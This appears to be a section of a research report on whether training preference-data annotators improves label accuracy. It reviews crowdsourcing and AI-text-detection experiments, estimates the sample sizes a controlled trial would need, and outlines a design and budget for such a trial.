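Suppose that 5% of a project's pairs contain a fluent answer with a false statement, and annotators choose that answer 70% of the time. On all other pairs they choose correctly 95% of the time. Their overall error rate is then only about 8%, which the experiments with random noise would suggest is nearly harmless. But on pairs like the one about Marie Curie, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher, and collecting more labels from the same people will only reinforce this error.

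## What do controlled comparisons of annotator training show?

Two searches of arXiv found no study that assigned annotators of preference data to training or no training and then scored both groups on items with known answers. The searches did not cover other databases or the wider web, and a developer could have run such a trial without publishing it. The nearest comparisons come mostly from other kinds of work, such as telling human writing from machine writing or answering hard questions with a search engine. In those tasks, brief training raised accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points, though some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The project with the largest gain also dismissed weak workers, so the gain can't be attributed to training alone.

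### Practice with the right answer shown

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether short texts came from a person or from OpenAI's GPT-3. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes, and each worker judged five. Workers without training were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers then repeated the task with new workers, who first received one of three short trainings.

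| Training | What workers received first | Accuracy | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minimal instructions | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | Advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style | 52% | $1.25 |
| Examples | Three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess | 55% | $1.75 |
| Comparison | The same three texts, each beside a text from the other source | 53% | $2.25 |

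Each row covers 390 people. Only the five-point gain from examples was statistically significant, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. With five judgments per person, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 22 points.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to training, because the untrained group came from the earlier run. However, they used the same texts and admission rules for both groups and did not drop anyone for doing badly in the training. Differences in who took part are therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, although the longer and better-paid versions may have kept slightly different people.

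Clark and colleagues concluded that no method reliably improved accuracy across the three kinds of text. With examples, accuracy rose by 8.6 points on stories, 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news, but none of the gains was significant alone. Each kind of text had only 650 judgments per training method, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about eight points or more. The experiment was too small to show whether training helps with recipes but not with news.

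Training also changed what people looked at. In a sample of 150 explanations from workers who had practiced on examples, half of the reasons concerned the content of the text, compared with a quarter among untrained workers. Reasons about form, such as spelling or style, fell from 47% to 33%. The same change would be desirable in annotators who read the two Curie answers. However, the share of workers who said they were "definitely" right rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose much less.

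Agreement among workers was close to zero throughout and did not rise with accuracy. It was highest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, among story readers who had received the written instructions, and they were right exactly half the time.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 native Czech speakers to two groups. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. They chose the one they thought a person had written and said how confident they were. One group learned after every pair whether the choice was right, and the other learned its results only at the end. Neither group received explanations or advice about what to look for.

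People who received immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident. An annotator who confidently prefers fluent but incorrect responses may therefore have no reason to change until someone points out a mistake.

This design comes closest to a trial of preference annotators, because people chose between two texts, one choice was objectively correct, and the groups differed only in feedback. But participants could improve by learning the habits of one model's prose, which is a different skill and helps little in judging whether an answer is true. Feedback also continued through the whole experiment, so the result doesn't show how long the improvement would last without it.

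### Trying first or reading a good solution

Checking facts in chatbot answers is more like the task in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). Workers on Mechanical Turk answered questions that had one correct answer and usually took several web searches, and they wrote down each step. The researchers assigned 1,872 workers in rotation to five conditions. Every group answered five test questions, and all but the untrained group first went through two training questions.

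| Condition | Training | Share who finished at least one test question | Accuracy on test questions | Average pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 53% | 48% | $0 |
| Extra practice | Solve two questions, no feedback | 25% | 54% | $2.43 |
| Practice with feedback | Solve two questions, then see an expert's solution to each | 26% | 51% | $2.44 |
| Expert examples | Read an expert's solution to two questions | 52% | 61% | $0.20 |
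| Reviewing | Judge other workers' solutions to two questions | 44% | 55% | $1.00 |

Expert examples and reviewing each beat no training after a correction for multiple comparisons, but only expert examples did when the comparison used average scores per worker. A 13-point gain is small to medium by the conventions of education research, but reading two solutions takes only minutes.

Dropout makes some of these comparisons unreliable. About three quarters of the people who had to solve two extra questions left before finishing a test question. If weaker workers were more likely to leave, average accuracy would rise without anyone learning. The untrained group and the group with expert examples lost almost the same share of people, so the rise in accuracy from 48% to 61% between them is the most trustworthy result in the table, though different kinds of people may have left each group.

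Practice with feedback, which most preference projects use, did worst of the four kinds of training in this study. The researchers looked at the errors to find out why. Many questions had several steps, and workers often submitted the answer to an intermediate step. Workers who had compared their own answers with an expert's made this mistake least often. They scored 84% on an easy question where it was one of the few errors people made, against 67% for untrained workers. On a question that didn't invite this mistake, they scored 26%, against 43% for untrained workers.

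Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked only for their own mistakes and did not study how the expert searched. Those who got the practice questions right may also have put in less effort afterwards. With so much dropout, neither explanation is certain. If the first explanation is right, an annotator whose reviewer points out the wrong prize category for Marie Curie may learn to check prize categories and little else. A full example of how an experienced annotator checks an answer, including which claims to look up first, might teach more.

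The evidence does not show which order is better. The most effective training in Clark's experiment also had people guess before showing them the answer. Each text took about a minute, and a few lines of explanation could cover everything relevant.

On a five-point scale, workers who read expert examples rated the training 4.08 for helping them understand the task, 3.64 for helping them find the right answer, and 3.25 for improving their search ability in general. The workers learned partly what the researchers wanted, but their accuracy also rose when measured against answers that did not depend on the researchers' taste.

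A second experiment compared three kinds of training with new workers. Accuracy was 59% after expert examples, 57% after reviewing randomly chosen solutions by other workers, and 59% after reviewing a short solution and then a long one. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't confirm that training works. A subgroup of 34 people who had reviewed only medium and long solutions reached 69%, but the researchers picked out this subgroup during the analysis, so a new experiment would have to test whether the result holds.

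### Training combined with selection

Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, tested something close to the full onboarding sequence. Workers marked whether sentences from the news stated, for example, that a person was born or lived in a place. They first took an interactive tutorial that corrected each mistake at once and made them fix it before continuing. They then answered five test questions, and anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave. During the real work, workers had to get at least 80% of their last ten hidden test questions right.

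An earlier project by Angeli and colleagues had collected crowdworkers' labels on the same 10,000 sentences, checking their work only with hidden test questions. Liu's team examined 200 random sentences labeled under both methods. Of the relations workers marked, 50% were correct under the earlier method and 77% under the new one. The share of true relations that workers found rose from 70% to 78%. F1, which combines these two measures, rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

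This is a large improvement, but the two groups were different people working at different times, and the second had passed a test. The tutorial and the dismissals could each explain much of the gain. The standard was also close to the researchers' own opinion. Two of them labeled the 200 sentences using the same official guidelines that the tutorial taught, agreed on 87%, and settled the rest by discussion.

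Some of those guidelines are conventions. For example, if a sentence says only that someone works in a city, workers must not mark that the person lives there, even though they probably do. A worker who hasn't taken the tutorial could reasonably guess that the person does, and the answer would be scored as wrong. Training on conventions like this one, or NVIDIA's rule for ties, should raise scores quickly.

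The new labels were more useful for training a system to find relations. Trained only on automatically generated labels, the system had an F1 of 0.40 on a separate hand-labeled test. Adding the earlier workers' labels raised it to 0.43, while adding the new labels for the same sentences raised it to 0.47. With a fixed budget, one label per sentence from these workers gave better results than a majority vote of three or more, which supports OpenAI's decision in 2020 to collect mostly single labels.

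Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned workers to one of four whole procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about short passages. The researchers wanted questions that people could answer but language models could not. One group only wrote questions, and a second also had to explain each one. The third and fourth took a tutorial and three rounds of practice with feedback, which came from the researchers in one group and mostly from other workers in the other. After each round, only the best 80% could continue, and about 20% of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

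People outscored one model by 13.9 points on questions written by workers who had received feedback from researchers, and by 7.0 points on questions written by workers with no training. Both figures cover only questions that a separate panel answered unanimously. Because workers were assigned at random, the training procedure probably caused the difference and made the questions harder. But the procedure also kept only the best fifth of the workers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from what they learned and how much from selection.

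The researchers measured how hard the questions were, not how accurately the workers judged. The panel agreed less on questions from the expert-trained group (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67) than on those from the untrained group (0.81), partly because the questions were harder. A project that judged its training by agreement alone would have considered the training a failure.

In the same experiment, feedback from fellow workers did not reliably make questions harder. The workers' agreement with each other on how to grade a question was only 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the researchers, so their feedback was noisy. In Doroudi's study, workers learned by reviewing each other's solutions. A preference project might therefore gain more from having new annotators review others' labels than from giving them other beginners' corrections.

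Requiring explanations did not help by itself. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48% were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial. Preference projects that ask annotators to justify each choice may also get filler unless someone reads and responds to the justifications.

Expert training also raised the cost of collecting each question from $1.75 to $3.76, and the researchers spent about 30 minutes grading each worker's output.

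Better instructions and pay can raise accuracy too. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment in which 307 annotators labeled images under different instructions and payment schemes. Those who had clear rules and a bonus for accuracy were the most accurate, at 86.7%. If a trial also gave its trained annotators clearer written rules or better pay, it could not show how much the practice itself had contributed to their accuracy.

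### When only agreement or choices change

Only one comparison in this section used chatbot answers, and it gave all annotators the same training. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students label 720 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data. The training was a one-hour interactive session with deliberately general instructions. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers.

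Two students gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or no preference) on 54% of pairs when the researchers derived the verdicts from separate ratings of each answer, and on 59% when the students compared the answers directly. Chance-corrected agreement was almost identical, at 0.38 and 0.40. The researchers didn't measure accuracy. They also had no untrained group, so the results don't show whether the hour of training had any effect.

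Controlled comparisons show how much labels vary for reasons other than training. A student who judged the same pair in two labeling formats gave the same verdict only 60% of the time. If a company changed its labeling format while introducing a new course, many labels would change, and the company could easily attribute the changes to the course. A comparison of trained and untrained annotators therefore has to use the same format for both.

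Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that one video could change people's choices when no option was correct. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then saw 15 pairs of clips of the car and chose which behavior they preferred, to help improve the car. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, and both were legal.

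People who saw the crash video preferred cautious driving more often than people who saw the good driving video (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, so a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious score than one from the good driving group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included 138 of 259 participants, after attention checks and a step to make the groups equal in size, and only answers given with extreme confidence.

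The choices changed, but there was no right answer to judge them against, so it is unclear whether they improved. Dandekar and colleagues argue that the best label depends on what the car can do, since a route along a cliff may suit a perfect driver but be dangerous for a poor one. In their simulations, an agent that never acted at random earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labeler knew this, and 3.47 when the labeler believed it acted at random half the time.

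The argument applies only loosely to chatbots, because an annotator usually judges a finished answer, not what the model might do next. But the priming effect could still occur. Annotators who have just finished a practice batch full of planted errors may come to distrust fluent answers in general, and researchers may unintentionally steer labels through the examples they choose. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people a representative sample of what the system does.

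### How many people a decisive trial needs

Suppose untrained annotators choose the better answer on 72% of known-answer pairs, and a developer wants to know whether training raises this to 77%. OpenAI raised agreement by the same five percentage points by pooling three labels per pair, so training that raised accuracy by that much could save the cost of two extra labels per pair.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracy rates. If every judgment were independent, the number needed in each group would be

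$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Using 0.72 and 0.77 gives about 1,190 judgments per group.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some annotators are better than others. If each person makes $m$ judgments and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 judgments each and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the trial needs about 4,100 judgments, or 82 people, in each of its two groups. Each group would be about twice the size of InstructGPT's whole team of about 40.

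Even a correlation of 0.05 means that annotators' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about ten points, so roughly two thirds of them would be between 62% and 82% accurate. In a small trial, chance could easily put more of the accurate annotators in one group.

The size of the effect matters even more:

| Accuracy rises from 72% to | Independent judgments per group | Judgments per group with correlation | People per group |
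|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 274 | 950 | 19 |
| 77% | 1,190 | 4,100 | 82 |
| 75% | 3,390 | 11,700 | 234 |

A trial of training for chatbot annotators would need only a few dozen people to detect an effect as large as that of expert examples on web searches, but well over a hundred to detect one as large as that of Clark's three practice texts.

Collecting more judgments from each person helps only a little. With 200 judgments each instead of 50, the trial would still need 65 people per group, and no number of judgments would bring that below about 60, because people would still differ from one another.

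Testing everyone before the trial starts is a better use of money. If each person first judges 50 pairs without feedback, the researchers can adjust the final scores for that person's initial skill. Under the same assumptions, first and final scores would have a correlation of about 0.72, and the adjustment would reduce the number of people needed to about 39 per group. This assumes training helps strong and weak annotators by similar amounts. A vendor as large as Scale AI could run a trial of that size on part of one project.

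### What the trial would compare

Any screening has to come before random assignment, so that both groups contain people who would normally get the job. Both groups should then receive the same written guidelines, labeling form, time limits and pay. The training group could get preparation like that described in *MENLO* for its expert annotators. The researchers held and recorded live sessions on the guidelines and gave practice tests on each rating category. Anyone who scored below 80% against the researchers' labels received more training instead of losing the job. The other group would spend the same number of paid hours labeling ordinary pairs without feedback, since extra experience alone might improve judgment.

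The researchers should ask everyone they assigned to take the final test, including people who did badly in training, and count all the results. Otherwise, dropout like that in Doroudi's experiment could be mistaken for learning. Paying for training time would help keep people in the trial.

The test pairs need answers the trainers did not choose, such as programs that pass or fail a test suite, solutions to math problems, and factual answers with planted errors. In half the pairs, the better-written answer should be the correct one. If the polished answer were always wrong, annotators could score well by distrusting good prose, and the pair about Marie Curie would become too easy. The people who write the practice material should not see the test, which should include subjects the practice did not cover.

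Both groups would also label ordinary preference pairs that the researchers had already labeled. If training raised agreement with the researchers on these pairs but did not change accuracy on the known-answer pairs, it would have taught annotators the researchers' preferences without making them better at finding errors.

A further check would show whether training teaches annotators the researchers' own mistakes. Before seeing the answer key, the researchers would label a large pool of known-answer pairs at the speed they expect of annotators. They would add pairs they got wrong to the trial and report the results on those pairs separately. If trained annotators did worse on these pairs than untrained ones, they would have learned the researchers' errors along with their standards.

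The published experiments with known answers tested people only during the training or immediately after it. A second test several weeks later, after ordinary paid work, would show whether the gain lasts.

Having 164 people judge 50 pairs each would cost about $34,000 at ten minutes per pair and $25 an hour. Training half of them for seven hours, roughly what Nangia's final-round workers received, would add $14,000. Writing and checking the test pairs would cost extra. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have offered attorneys, the judgments alone would cost more than half a million dollars.
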